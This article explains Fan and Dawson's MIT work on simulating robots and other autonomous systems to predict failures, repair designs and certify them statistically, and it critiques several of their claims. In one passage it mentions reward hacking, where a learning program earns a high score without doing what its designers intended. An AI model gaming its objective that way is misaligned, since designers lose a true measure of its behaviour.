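# Chuchu Fan and Charles Dawson on predicting failures and certifying robot designs

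## Testing an autonomous system before it is deployed

Chuchu Fan and Charles Dawson are engineers who study how autonomous systems fail. Fan is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she leads the Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab, and Dawson was a doctoral student in that lab until 2024. The software they wrote together runs a simulated system under many conditions to find those in which it would fail, then adjusts the system's design to make the failures rarer or less severe. They use "autonomous system" broadly, to include drones, robot arms, self-driving cars and electricity networks in which a computer decides how much each generator should produce. Dawson writes on his website that "power grids, buildings, and HVAC are robots too" (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning). Since his doctorate, he has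 helped the Massachusetts energy department plan how the state manages electricity demand.

Fan came to the subject from formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to prove that a computer system behaves as intended. Her doctoral dissertation applied them to autonomous systems and won the Association for Computing Machinery's dissertation award for 2020. "At REALM, we give every machine learning algorithm a proof," she said of her lab in MIT's *Designing Safe and Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2023). Dawson's doctoral work doesn't quite fit that description, because most of it produces evidence from simulated runs rather than a proof that the robot is safe.

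Dawson collected that work in his 2024 thesis, *Breaking things so you don't have to*, which makes four contributions. The first is a general-purpose framework that optimises a whole robot design and then estimates statistically how badly the design could behave. The second searches for bad cases more efficiently by using an optimiser to look for violations of a formal specification, a precise logical statement of what the robot should do. The third treats the search as Bayesian inference, so it returns many different failures. The fourth uses noisy operating data to infer the likely causes of failures that have already happened. Dawson tried it on scheduling failures in a nationwide air transport network.

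### Why lists and field tests fall short

Engineers have long guided their designs by listing likely failures, judging the risk of each and planning a remedy. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, start from the observation that this gets harder to do by hand as systems grow more complex.

Part of the reason is that a robot has many interacting subsystems for sensing, perception, navigation and control, often with many adjustable parameters each. Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable Programming*, write that mechanical and electrical engineers have software to design and check a structure or a circuit, while robot engineers rely on experience and tedious tuning. The robot's surroundings add more uncertainty. Suppose a drone's position sensor is slightly noisy and its controller corrects errors very quickly. Either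 property alone may do no harm, but in a gusty wind the two together might make the drone swing back and forth. An engineer who checked the parts one at a time could easily miss this. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, similarly argue that flaws in self-driving cars often arise where components meet, so testing the components separately is insufficient.

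Dawson said in MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission* that "the flavor of failures is going to shift" as people rely more on automated decisions. He expects failures to come less from mechanical faults and more from the interaction between automated decision-making and the physical world. The Texas blackout of 2021 was one reason he and Fan extended their work from robots to larger systems.

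Real-world tests of the finished machine would catch some of these interactions, but O'Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety clearly. That driving would put the public at risk. In a June 2026 article for engineers, Machine Design's *In Robotics Adoption, Safety Is Just as Important as Capability*, Fan wrote that companies without better tools may run their robots repeatedly in the hope of finding a rare failure, which is costly and inefficient and can still miss improbable but important problems.

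In the same article, Fan divides robot safety into three levels. Functional safety means that the robot stays within hard constraints that prevent harm to people and property. Behavioural safety means that people can predict what it will do. System-level safety concerns how probable failures are, how severe they would be and what they would cost, which is what an insurer wants to know. Fan considers these extraordinarily hard to estimate because few robots have worked among people for long periods, so there is very little data. Simulators can provide more data, but someone still has to show that the simulated runs resemble reality.

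### The model behind the tests

Dawson and Fan's two main methods describe a test in nearly the same way. Take a robot arm that has to push a bottle aside to reach something else without knocking the bottle over, one of the tasks in their 2023 paper. Some of the numbers that decide the outcome are the designer's to choose. These are the design parameters, x, and for the pushing robot they are the roughly 1,200 weights of a small neural network that plans the push. The designer has no say over the exogenous parameters, y. There are seven of them in this task, covering the bottle's inertia and friction and the errors in the robot's measurements. A simulator S takes both sets of numbers and computes what happens:

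ξ = S(x, y)

Here ξ is the trace, a step-by-step record of the run. A cost function J gives the trace a single score, which is higher for worse behaviour, such as the bottle falling over. Since the trace depends only on x and y, we can write the cost as J(x, y).

The 2022 paper requires the simulator to be deterministic, with all randomness entering through y. If the bottle falls in one run, the engineer can therefore replay that run exactly, or repeat it with the same y and a different x to see whether another design would have prevented the fall.

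A failure mode is a setting of y that gives a particular design a high cost, such as a top-heavy bottle on a surface that grips it. The same bottle may be harmless to a design that pushes lower down. A repair is a change to x that lowers the cost on the failure modes found so far. Fan told MIT News that prediction and repair are "two sides to the coin", because anyone who can predict a failure should be able to predict how to avoid it. The two are closely related in the model, where one search changes y to raise J and the other changes x to lower it, both using the same simulator. But any driving policy is subject to crashes that other drivers cause, as O'Kelly and colleagues point out. Even when the y that leads to such a crash is known, there may be no x that avoids it, and a repair can then at best make the crash milder.

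Both searches go faster with derivatives, which measure how much J changes when one parameter changes slightly. An engineer could estimate them by nudging each parameter up and down and rerunning the simulation. That takes two extra runs per parameter, so the pushing network would need about 2,400 runs for one step of improvement under one set of conditions. Automatic differentiation avoids these extra runs. A simulation is a sequence of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, each with a simple derivative, and the software combines these derivatives by the chain rule of calculus. Working backwards from J, it obtains the exact derivative for every parameter in one pass. In the 2023 experiments, this typically made the computation two to three times as long. The engineer does have to write the simulator in a form that automatic differentiation can handle, which makes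 it a differentiable simulator. Dawson and Fan describe this requirement as stricter than treating the system as a black box but looser than having an explicit mathematical model of it.

The search must also account for which conditions are plausible, because most designs would fail with a bottle filled with lead, and the engineer would learn little from that. She expresses plausibility as a prior, the probability distribution she assumes for a parameter before running any test. She can estimate the prior for y from historical data or construct it from the conditions in which the system will operate. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why the prior matters with a self-driving car that swerves worst when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles an hour. A tester whose cars will drive only in New York City would rather know about a smaller swerve when a pedestrian steps towards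 the car.

The 2023 method puts a prior on x as well. Although the designer chooses x, the prior is a convenient way to record which designs are feasible, by giving unworkable ones a low probability. The 2022 method needs only a way to draw random samples of y, and it states the limits on x as explicit constraints.

In both, the search adjusts numbers within a design whose outline a person has already fixed. For example, the software can retune the arm that pushes the bottle, but it cannot add a second arm. Dawson and Fan chose this narrow scope to leave the architecture to the engineer's judgment.

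### Earlier ways to find failures

Formal verification, the most ambitious of the older approaches, aims to prove that a system has no failures. Engineers represent the system in mathematics or logic and consider every possible execution. Industry has used such methods for decades. Intel invested heavily in them after a flaw in the Pentium processor's division algorithm, discovered in 1994, cost the company $475 million. Designers of aircraft control systems and spacecraft use them too. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal verification can find a failure if one exists and otherwise prove that there are none.

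Verification requires a symbolic model, a description in equations or logical formulas that an algorithm can reason about. For the pushing robot, the model would have to cover friction, contact and the neural network. If the system used a camera, the model would also have to describe how every scene turns into an image. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) give vision as their example of a case where such a model is often difficult or impossible to construct. Corso and colleagues note that researchers can verify properties of small neural networks, but that networks with millions of weights are generally too large.

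For self-driving cars, it is hard even to say what to prove. O'Kelly and colleagues imagine a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that counts as correct depends on who else was nearby and on exceptions that the people who wrote the specification may not have foreseen.

Adversarial optimisation searches for the worst case instead of trying to cover every case. Researchers treat the problem as a game in which the environment picks y to raise the cost J and the designer responds with an x that lowers it. The gradient-based version starts from some y and repeatedly uses the derivatives of J to take a small step in the direction that makes the run worse. This is quick, but the search can get stuck at a local maximum near its starting point. If the bottle falls when it is top-heavy and also when the robot misjudges its position, a search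 that begins near the first condition may never reach the second. Gradient-free versions get stuck less often but need more computation, and Dawson and colleagues add that they struggle when there are many parameters to search.

A narrow set of failures is also a poor basis for repair, because retraining a design on a few similar cases tends to fit it to those cases and make it less robust elsewhere. Dawson said in MIT News that engineers lose much of a system's complexity when they condense everything into the single most severe or most likely failure. "Instead, we wanted to prioritize identifying a diversity of failures," he said. His criticism also applies to a 2022 method he developed with Fan for planning robot motions from logical specifications, which the 2023 paper lists among the local searches.

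Other researchers had already turned from optimisation to sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability of an accident in ordinary traffic. They learned a model of human driving from US highway recordings, placed a self-driving system in simulated traffic based on this model, and measured how often it came within a dangerously short time of a collision. With plain random sampling, estimating a probability p to within a relative error ε takes on the order of 1/(pε²) runs, so an accident that occurs once in 100,000 runs requires about ten million runs for 10% accuracy. Their sampler instead learned to draw dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, and reweighting corrected the estimate for this bias. It produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events for the same effort.

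Zhou and colleagues used sampling to understand how a system behaves. The user of their program, RoCUS, specifies a behaviour, such as jerky motion, and the program searches for situations that are likely under the prior and show that behaviour strongly. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that draw samples from a distribution by taking many small random steps.

Either sampler gives the engineer a varied collection of cases, which adversarial optimisation tends not to do, but she must then decide for herself what to change in the design. O'Kelly and colleagues rank the dangerous scenarios by likelihood, so she can see what to fix first. Zhou and colleagues improved one controller after studying the samples, but they had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. Dawson and Fan also consider it a weakness that neither group's sampler used derivatives of the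 simulator, because rare failures become harder to hit by chance as the number of exogenous parameters grows.

### What a test can show and what takes a proof

A single simulated run in which the bottle falls proves that the design can fail, at least in the simulator, and the value of y shows how. Even a thousand runs in which the bottle stays upright are much less conclusive. Each adds some confidence, as Corso and colleagues put it, but covering a black-box system completely could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

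Suppose a design fails with probability p when y is drawn at random from the prior. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is then (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p is 1 in 1,000 and N is 3,000. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. She cannot say that it is zero, and this bound is wrong if the prior doesn't match the bottles the robot will actually encounter.

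The calculation works only for random draws. An algorithm that steers y towards failures finds them much sooner, but the number it finds does not directly measure how often they would happen in use. Dawson and Fan's 2022 method draws conditions at random to obtain a statistical certificate, which is a bound on bad behaviour that comes with a confidence level. Their 2023 method steers the conditions towards failures.

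Only a proof, or an exhaustive check that amounts to one, can rule out failure for every y in a continuous range, such as every bottle with a centre of mass between two given heights. The hard constraints of Fan's functional level require that kind of guarantee, while sampling can address the insurer's question about probability and severity. But a proof applies to a model, and if the model has the friction wrong, the real bottle may fall over even though the theorem is true. Simulated tests have the same weakness, and Dawson and Fan acknowledge that their method can predict only failures the simulator can produce.

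## Optimising a robot design and certifying it statistically

Engineers usually choose a design, simulate it and see how well it performs. Dawson said in MIT News' *MIT engineers devise a recipe for improving any autonomous robotic system* that he and Fan wanted to start from the performance instead and ask "what is the design that gets us there?" Their 2022 method adjusts the design parameters x to lower the cost J, then runs new simulations to estimate how badly the finished design could perform.

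### What the optimiser minimises

The simplest goal would be a low average cost over the conditions the robot may meet. But a design can have a low average and still fail badly now and then. Suppose one design costs 5 in each of ten equally likely conditions, while another costs 0 in nine of them and 40 in the tenth. The erratic design has the lower average, 4. Dawson and Fan relate this to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a program earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They therefore add a penalty for variance, the average squared distance of the cost from its mean:

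minimise over x: mean of J(x, y) + λ × variance of J(x, y)

The weight λ sets how heavily variance counts, and they used 0.1. In the example, the erratic design has a variance of 144, so its total rises to 18.4, while the steady design's total stays at 5. The software estimates both terms from N simulated runs, each with its own random draw of y. They used N = 512 in both experiments.

Dawson and Fan call the penalty a heuristic and justify it with Cantelli's inequality. For a cost with mean m and variance V, the chance of reaching some higher level t is at most V / (V + (t − m)²). If the mean is 1 and a cost of 9 would be a disaster, cutting the variance from 4 to 1 lowers this bound from about 6% to 1.5%. The true probability may be well below the bound, so it need not fall by the same amount. The penalty also applies to unusually good runs, since they add to the variance too.

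To improve x, the optimiser needs the derivative of this objective with respect to every design parameter. Estimating these by finite differences, which means nudging each parameter up and down, would take 2nN extra runs per step for n parameters, or 6,144 runs for a design with 6 parameters and 464,896 for one with 454. Automatic differentiation gets all the derivatives from the original 512 runs, though each run takes longer. A standard optimiser then uses the derivatives to choose the next x within the engineer's limits.

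### Placing beacons and pushing a box

In the first experiment, a wheeled robot must drive through a narrow gap between two obstacles. It measures its heading and its distance from two beacons. An extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for combining noisy measurements, uses these to estimate the robot's position. Navigation software uses the estimate to find a path, and a controller steers the robot along it. The robot's movements affect the next measurements, so an error in one subsystem can spread to the others.

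The designer chooses six numbers: the two coordinates of each of two beacons, and two gains that set how strongly the controller corrects errors. The 363 exogenous parameters are the robot's starting position and heading, and the noise in its motion and measurements at each of 60 time steps. The objective function penalises errors in the position estimate, distance from the goal and closeness to obstacles.

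On a laptop, the optimiser took 3 minutes 34 seconds. It moved the beacons off to the side, which stopped the robot from drifting, and it improved performance by a factor of 8.4. That factor refers to the cost function, which gives squared estimation errors 100 times the weight of squared distance from the goal, so the robot didn't necessarily stop 8.4 times closer to its goal. When Dawson and Fan tried both designs on a real robot, the initial one finished about 10 cm from the target and the optimised one within 5 cm, with no further tuning. They had no physical beacons, so they worked out the robot's position from its wheels and a laser scanner, computed the distances beacons would have measured, and gave the robot only those. The trial therefore tested the navigation and control on real hardware, but not the assumed beacon noise.

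In the other experiment, two robots push a box to a chosen position and angle. A small neural network plans a curved path for each robot, and a controller follows it. The network's weights and two controller gains make up the 454 design parameters. The 13 exogenous parameters are the box's mass, three friction coefficients, the robots' starting positions and angles, and the target for the box. Dawson and Fan treat the target as exogenous because the designer doesn't know in advance which one a user will choose. The optimiser must therefore find a design that works for many targets.

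This took 45 minutes 32 seconds and improved performance by 44%. The remaining mean squared error, which adds squared metres to squared radians, was 0.0964. That corresponds to a typical error of 31 cm if all of it is in position, or 18 degrees if all of it is in angle. The targets lay within a square 50 cm on a side, so the planner was still far from precise on average. But it pushed a real box to its target without further tuning.

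### What the derivatives and the variance penalty contributed

Dawson and Fan repeated both optimisations with finite differences in place of automatic differentiation. For the box, automatic differentiation gave a similar result nearly 19 times faster, which they round up to 20 in the abstract. At the measured ratio, finite differences would have needed about 14 hours. For the beacons, automatic differentiation took 32% less time and found a design with a lower average cost and lower variance.

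MIT News reported a larger time saving for the beacons, five minutes instead of 15 with conventional methods, which is hard to reconcile with the 32% figure. Fan also said in the article that the tool could save "exponentially more time" on systems with more parameters. By the paper's count, the saving grows linearly, because doubling the number of parameters doubles the number of extra runs that finite differences require. Linear growth still gives a large saving for a neural network with hundreds of weights.

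The evidence for the variance penalty is weaker. Dawson and Fan repeated each optimisation without the penalty (λ = 0). In the beacon experiment, the penalty also lowered the average cost, which surprised them because they had expected to trade some average performance for consistency. They suspect that the penalty smooths the objective, making a good design easier to find. In the box experiment, they saw no clear benefit.

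### Estimating the worst case

After a million simulated runs, an engineer knows the largest error among those runs, but a longer test might produce a larger one. Dawson and Fan estimate how much larger with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Averages of many independent draws tend to follow a bell curve. Maxima have a similar law: if the maximum of a growing sample, suitably rescaled, settles into any stable distribution, that distribution belongs to a single family, the generalised extreme value distribution. The probability that the maximum is at most z is then

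G(z) = exp(−[1 + κ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/κ))

where μ sets the location of the curve, σ its spread and κ its shape.

If κ is negative, the curve has an upper end at μ − σ/κ. With μ = 0.15 m, σ = 0.01 m and κ = −0.2, for example, the error could never exceed 0.20 m. If κ is zero or positive, the curve has no upper end, and the engineer can state only a level that the maximum will stay below with a given probability.

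To fit the curve, the software divides the simulated runs into equal blocks and keeps the largest value from each. It then uses MCMC to find which values of μ, σ and κ are plausible given those maxima. Dawson and Fan take the 97% level of each parameter, a deliberately high estimate. If even this value of κ is negative, they report a finite upper bound.

They applied this to the optimised beacon design with 1,000 blocks of 1,000 runs. They measured the largest error in the robot's estimate of its position rather than the cost J, since the procedure works for any number computed from the trace. The 97% level of κ was 0.059, which is positive, so they could not conclude that the error has an upper limit. They reported a high-confidence bound of 0.21 m.

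The same procedure can estimate sensitivity, meaning how much a change in conditions can alter the result. The software draws two settings of the exogenous parameters, y₁ and y₂, and computes the slope between them:

|J(x, y₁) − J(x, y₂)| / ‖y₁ − y₂‖

It then fits an extreme value distribution to the largest slopes. For the box-pushing design, Dawson and Fan varied only the friction coefficients and used 500 blocks of 1,000 pairs. The 97% level of κ was again positive, at 0.118, so they could not conclude that the slope has a limit. Their 97% bound on the slope was 0.63 metres per unit of friction. Each coefficient could vary over a range of 0.2, so under this bound, moving one across its whole range would change the result by at most about 13 cm. They held the box's mass and target fixed, and the figure may differ for other targets.

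Dawson and Fan hoped the variance penalty would also reduce sensitivity, but the inequality they cite supports this only indirectly. It shows that a design with low sensitivity has low variance when the exogenous parameters are independent. A design with low variance can still be sensitive, because its cost can be nearly constant overall but jump at one friction value.

### What "certified" means here

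In formal verification, a certificate normally backs up a proof. Dawson and Fan used "certifiable" in their title, but "statistical safety verification", the phrase Dawson later used in his thesis, fits the results better. Neither experiment produced a hard bound. In the beacon experiment, none was possible because the robot's starting position follows a normal distribution, which has no limits. The filter's first estimate is the average starting position, so in principle its first error can be any size.

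Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, apply extreme value theory to a problem that does have a finite maximum, because the quantity they bound is continuous over a closed and bounded set of states. They want to show that a system will settle back to rest from any starting state in a given region. Under further assumptions about how the quantity behaves near its maximum, they prove that the shape parameter must be negative, and their program rejects any fit in which it isn't. They still call the result a "conditional statistical certificate", because they cannot guarantee that the sampler has explored the region well enough. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) makes a similar assumption about the tail, but fits a curve to every sample above a high threshold instead of one maximum per block.

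Certification to 0.21 m also does not guarantee that the robot's error will stay below that level over its lifetime. If the largest error in a block of 1,000 runs has a 97% chance of staying below 0.21 m, then about one run in 33,000 exceeds it. A fleet that made 100,000 such runs would complete 100 blocks, so its chance of never exceeding 0.21 m would be 0.97 to the power 100, or about 5%. The true chance may be higher, because the fitted parameters are deliberately pessimistic.

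Dawson and Fan checked their fitted curves against simulated data with one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap in one direction between two cumulative probability curves. For both experiments, they rejected the hypothesis that the cautious 97% curve underestimates the worst case (p = 0.034 for the beacons) and concluded that it does not.

That conclusion is too strong. In the documentation for SciPy's *ks_1samp*, a common Python version of the test, the hypothesis covers every point on the curves, so rejecting it shows a difference in the other direction only for "at least one x". Dawson and Fan's tests therefore show that the fitted curve is cautious for at least one error size. It could still be too optimistic for others, including the very large errors that matter most. In the box experiment, the test rejected the hypothesis even though the observed curve strayed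 slightly outside the range between the 3% and 97% fits.

An engineer can also get a bound without fitting a curve. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) extend the calculation for a string of failure-free runs to costs, by counting a run as a failure if its cost exceeds the largest seen so far. For the million runs behind the beacon certificate, this gives 97% confidence that the probability of a new run exceeding their largest error is at most about 3.5 in a million. The method requires no assumption about the tail, but it cannot estimate how far a new error might exceed the largest one observed.

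Vincent and colleagues also show that confidence falls when an engineer compares several designs. If she computes a 97% confidence bound for each of ten designs and chooses the one with the lowest bound, her confidence in that bound can drop to about 74% (0.97^10), since it may be the lowest only because the runs were lucky. Dawson and Fan want engineers to use their analysis repeatedly while refining a design, so this correction matters for their method too.

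All these figures depend on the simulator and the distribution of y matching reality. The box experiment shows how a differentiable simulator can depart from reality. In the usual textbook model, friction acts at full strength as soon as an object slides. Dawson and Fan made friction increase gradually with sliding speed, reaching full strength at 0.3 metres per second, which avoids a sudden jump in the forces. A box that has to travel at most about 70 cm in four seconds probably spends much of that time below this speed, where the simulated friction is weaker than the textbook value.

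Vincent and colleagues calculate how much such a mismatch weakens a bound. If the probability that the cost stays below some level could be one percentage point lower in reality than in simulation, the engineer must subtract that point from the probability she claims. Their method then cannot support a claim about events rarer than one run in 100, however many simulations she runs. Hardware trials like Dawson and Fan's are useful evidence that a design works outside the simulator, but a laboratory could hardly run enough of them to check a one-in-33,000 event.

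Anyone can repeat the analysis, since MIT-REALM's *architect_rss_22* provides the code for both experiments, including the worst-case and sensitivity calculations. It comes with a warning that research code "may contain sharp edges".

Dawson and Fan acknowledge that their method needs a very large number of samples to capture rare events, because it draws conditions at random without knowing which are dangerous. A failure that happens once in ten million runs has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million runs. If it has a different cause from the ordinary errors, such as a wheel losing its grip, its severity can't be estimated from those errors. To find such failures sooner, Dawson and Fan suggest adversarial testing or importance sampling, the reweighting technique that O'Kelly and colleagues used for traffic accidents.

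## Predicting and repairing failures by sampling

Dawson and Fan's 2023 method lies between random testing and a search for the single worst case. It samples conditions from a distribution that favours those in which a design performs badly. It samples repairs from a second distribution, which favours designs that perform well.

### Turning cost into probability

The failures come from

p(y | x) ∝ p(y) × exp(J(x, y))

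where p(y) is the prior and ∝ means "is proportional to". A condition has a high probability here if it is both plausible and costly. The repairs come from

p(x | current failures) ∝ p(x) × exp(−mean of J(x, y) over the current failures)

Statisticians call such distributions pseudo-posteriors. An ordinary Bayesian posterior is a prior reweighted by how well each value explains the data. Here there are no data, and the prior is reweighted by an exponential of the cost instead.

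Suppose a drone has one exogenous parameter y, the strength of a sideways gust, which is positive from the right and negative from the left. If y has a standard normal prior and the cost is J = 3|y|, gusts from either side are equally harmful, and the failure distribution is proportional to exp(3|y| − y²/2). This distribution peaks at y = 3 and y = −3, where it is about 90 times (e^4.5) higher than in calm air, at y = 0. Gradient ascent from y = 1 climbs to y = 3 and stops, so it misses the failures caused by gusts from the left.

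A sampler may take a long time to cross the valley between the peaks. Tempering makes the crossing easier by multiplying the cost by a factor λ that rises from near 0 to 1 over the run. At λ = 0.5, the peaks are at ±1.5 and only about three times as likely as the valley, so samples move freely between the two sides before the valley deepens. Dawson and Fan offer tempering as an option but found that none of their problems needed it. Their table of settings gives λ as e^(−5i) in round i, which is presumably a misprint because it would make λ fall over the run instead of rise.

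The gust example slightly overstates the advantage of sampling, because ten gradient searches from random starting points would find both peaks 511 times out of 512. Sampling has a clearer advantage when the cost has many shallow bumps. Gradient ascent stops at the first bump it reaches, while a sampler soon leaves a bump that is only two or three times as likely as its surroundings.

The exponential also makes the result depend on the units of cost. If J = 3|y| is a distance in metres and the engineer switches to centimetres, the cost becomes 300|y| and the peaks move to ±300, values that are practically impossible under the prior. Her choice of scale therefore determines how much plausibility is traded for severity.

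For the same reason, she can't treat the share of samples that fail as the drone's failure rate. If the drone fails whenever J exceeds 6, it fails in about 5% of conditions drawn from the prior, but in 84% of those drawn from the pseudo-posterior. The number of samples near each peak also doesn't show how often those conditions really occur. If J is only 2|y| for gusts from the left, the right-hand peak becomes about 12 times as likely as the left-hand one, and ten independent samples would miss the left-hand peak almost half the time.

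### Prediction and repair in turns

The software starts by drawing a population of candidate designs and a population of candidate failures from the priors. In the 2023 experiments, each population had five or ten members. The software then alternates between repair and prediction for 10 to 100 rounds.

To repair designs, the algorithm holds the failures fixed and moves every design five or ten small random steps through the repair distribution. Each step requires simulating every design under every current failure, which takes 100 runs for ten designs and ten failures. To predict failures, the algorithm picks the design that performs best under the current failures and moves the failures through the distribution for that design.

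The failures need updating because a repaired design can fail in new ways. Suppose the arm in the bottle-pushing task starts out pushing too hard, and the sampler finds top-heavy bottles that fall over. The repair makes the push gentler, so those bottles stay upright, but a heavy bottle on a high-friction surface may now not move at all. That also counts as a failure under the cost function, and the first round's list would not include it. At the end, the software returns the best design and the latest failures it found for that design, so the engineer can see what might still go wrong.

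The paper's text and pseudocode are not quite consistent about the prediction step. In the text, the step looks for conditions under which the single best design fails. In the pseudocode, it scores each condition by the lowest cost that any current design achieves under it, so a condition scores highly only if every design does badly. If one drone design fails in wind from the left and another in wind from the right, the pseudocode version would miss both failures, even though the engineer can build only one of the drones. The version in the text avoids this problem because it considers only the best design.

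### How the samples move

Any MCMC algorithm can do the sampling, and Dawson and Fan tried two. The gradient-free one, random-walk Metropolis-Hastings, proposes a new value by adding random noise to the current one. It always accepts the new value if it is more likely than the current one. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new value's likelihood divided by the current value's, and keeps the current value if it rejects the move. In the gust example, it would accept a move from y = 3 to y = 2 about 61% of the time (e^−0.5). In the long run, the fraction of samples in each region matches the target distribution.

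The gradient-based one, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), adds a push towards more likely values:

proposed y = current y + τ × slope of log p(y | x) + noise

The step size τ also sets the noise, which has variance 2τ. In the gust example, the slope at y = 1 is 2, so with τ = 0.01 the push is 0.02, while the noise is typically about 0.14. A single step is therefore mostly noise, but over many steps the noise largely cancels out while the push keeps the same direction. MALA accepts or rejects each move by a similar rule, corrected for the push.

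The push along the slope matters more when there are many parameters, because almost every random direction is then nearly perpendicular to the slope. The pushing network has roughly 1,200 weights, so only about 3% of a random step's length typically lies along the slope. The gradient-free sampler is for systems without a differentiable simulator.

Either sampler keeps making random moves after it has found a good region, so the final design is usually a little worse than the best one nearby. When gradients are available, Dawson and Fan can switch to plain gradient descent for the last rounds, for example the last 10 of 100. They call this "quenching" and report that it noticeably lowers the final cost without making the failures less diverse. In the gust example, it would pull every sample on the right to exactly 3 and every sample on the left to −3. Both kinds of failure remain, but the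 spread around each peak disappears, so the quenched set is no longer a sample from the pseudo-posterior.

### RADIUM's failure threshold

RADIUM, which Dawson and colleagues released in 2024 and published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025, extends the method to robots that steer by camera. It works on a policy, the program that turns sensor readings into actions, and can differentiate through every step from the scene to the image, the action and the resulting motion. Images make these derivatives less reliable, because a tiny movement can change a pixel abruptly when one object passes in front of another. MALA's acceptance test gives some protection because it can reject a large step caused by a bad gradient.

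The extension also changes both distributions by adding a threshold J*, the cost at which a run counts as a failure. The weight on a condition becomes

exp(−α[J* − J(x, y)]₊)

where [z]₊ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and α sets how strictly the threshold applies. (The software uses a smoothed version of this function.) Once the cost passes J*, the weight stops rising, and only the prior distinguishes one failure from another. With J* = 6 in the gust example, the peaks move from ±3 to ±2, the weakest gusts that make the drone fail. The sampler therefore looks for the most plausible failures and has no reason to chase the most extreme ones. As α grows, the distribution approaches the prior restricted to failures, and the samples then do show how common different failures are relative to one another. They still don't show how common failure is overall.

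For repairs, each policy x is weighted by exp(−α[J(x, y) − J*]₊), with the exponent averaged over the current failures y. Lowering a cost that is already below the threshold J* therefore doesn't increase a policy's weight. The prior on x favours policies close to the original one. Together, the weighting and the prior make the software less likely to rewrite a trained network of 64,000 weights or more for unnecessary improvements.

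### What the convergence theorem covers

Dawson and Fan prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of steps the gradient-based sampler, MALA, needs in each round grows roughly with d², where d is the number of parameters, rather than exponentially. The cost function must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. The logarithm of the prior must curve downwards by at least m everywhere outside a ball of radius R, and m must be larger than L so that the prior outweighs the cost function far from the centre.

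With a normal prior, the last condition rules out multiple peaks, which are the reason for sampling. The logarithm of a standard normal distribution curves downwards by 1 everywhere. If the cost always curves upwards by less than 1, their sum curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak, which gradient ascent would reach from any starting point. Two peaks with a valley between them, as in the gust example, require a cost that curves upwards by more than 1 somewhere in the valley.

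A prior that is flat in the middle allows several peaks, but then R must be large enough for the ball to contain the flat part. The bound grows quickly with R, because its full version, in the paper's appendix, contains the factor exp(40LR²). If each of d parameters can range from −1 to 1, the corners of that region lie √d from its centre, so the factor is at least exp(40Ld). Even with L = 0.01 and 100 parameters, that is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The version in the main text treats the factor as a constant, which is right only if L and R stay fixed as d grows. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, proved the underlying bound and say that it is polynomial in d when LR² grows no faster than the logarithm of d. Since this is an upper limit, the sampler may be far quicker in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why five or ten steps per round should be enough.

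Ma and colleagues also prove that, for some cost functions, any optimiser that works from function values and derivatives needs exponentially many steps to get close to the global optimum. They show that the number of steps in their guarantee for Langevin sampling, the family MALA belongs to, also becomes exponential if the goal is to find the optimum. They prove that sampling is faster only for drawing a representative set of samples, so an engineer who wants the single worst failure gets no guarantee of a speedup from switching to MALA.

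Dawson and Fan say the smoothness assumption fails for rigid contact but holds in most of their experiments. However, their costs for the power grid and the pushing arm contain hinge penalties, which are zero up to a limit and then rise in a straight line. The slope jumps at the limit, so no finite L exists. Their cost for drone formations takes a maximum over time, which generally causes the same kind of jump. MALA still converges eventually if such jumps are rare enough, but the theorem no longer bounds how long this takes.

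The theorem gives an upper bound on the number of steps MALA needs, but not on the number a gradient-free sampler needs. It therefore doesn't establish that gradients help, although Dawson and Fan draw that conclusion from it. The evidence for the advantage comes from their experiments, where MALA usually converged faster.

### Whether the alternation settles down

Even if sampling is perfect in every round, the two populations keep changing in response to each other. In *Efficiently predicting and repairing failure modes via sampling*, a talk for a NASA-funded research programme, Fan (2023) described this as a game between an optimiser and an adversary. Solving it means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

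The 2024 version of RADIUM includes a theorem about the long-run outcome of the game when each population has one member. The proof treats the loop as a Gibbs sampler, an MCMC algorithm that updates one variable at a time while holding the other fixed. If both update rules come from the same joint distribution of x and y, alternating them produces samples from that distribution. The theorem gives a formula for the joint distribution and states that policies prone to failure end up with a low probability.

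But the two rules generally don't come from any joint distribution, because one favours high costs and the other favours low ones. A case with two designs and two conditions, all equally likely under the priors, is enough to show it. Let the cost be a above J* when design and condition have the same number, and a below it when they differ, with α = 1:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
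| Design 1 | J* + a | J* − a |
| Design 2 | J* − a | J* + a |

Under the failure rule, the odds of condition 1 against condition 2 are e^a for design 1 and e^(−a) for design 2. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of e^(2a). Under the repair rule, the odds of design 1 against design 2 are e^(−a) in condition 1 and e^a in condition 2, which gives an odds ratio of e^(−2a). In any joint distribution of two variables, the odds ratio is the same whichever variable is held fixed. So unless a is zero, no joint distribution fits both rules, and the proof fails at its first step. The game also has no equilibrium in fixed choices, since whichever side is losing can always gain by switching.

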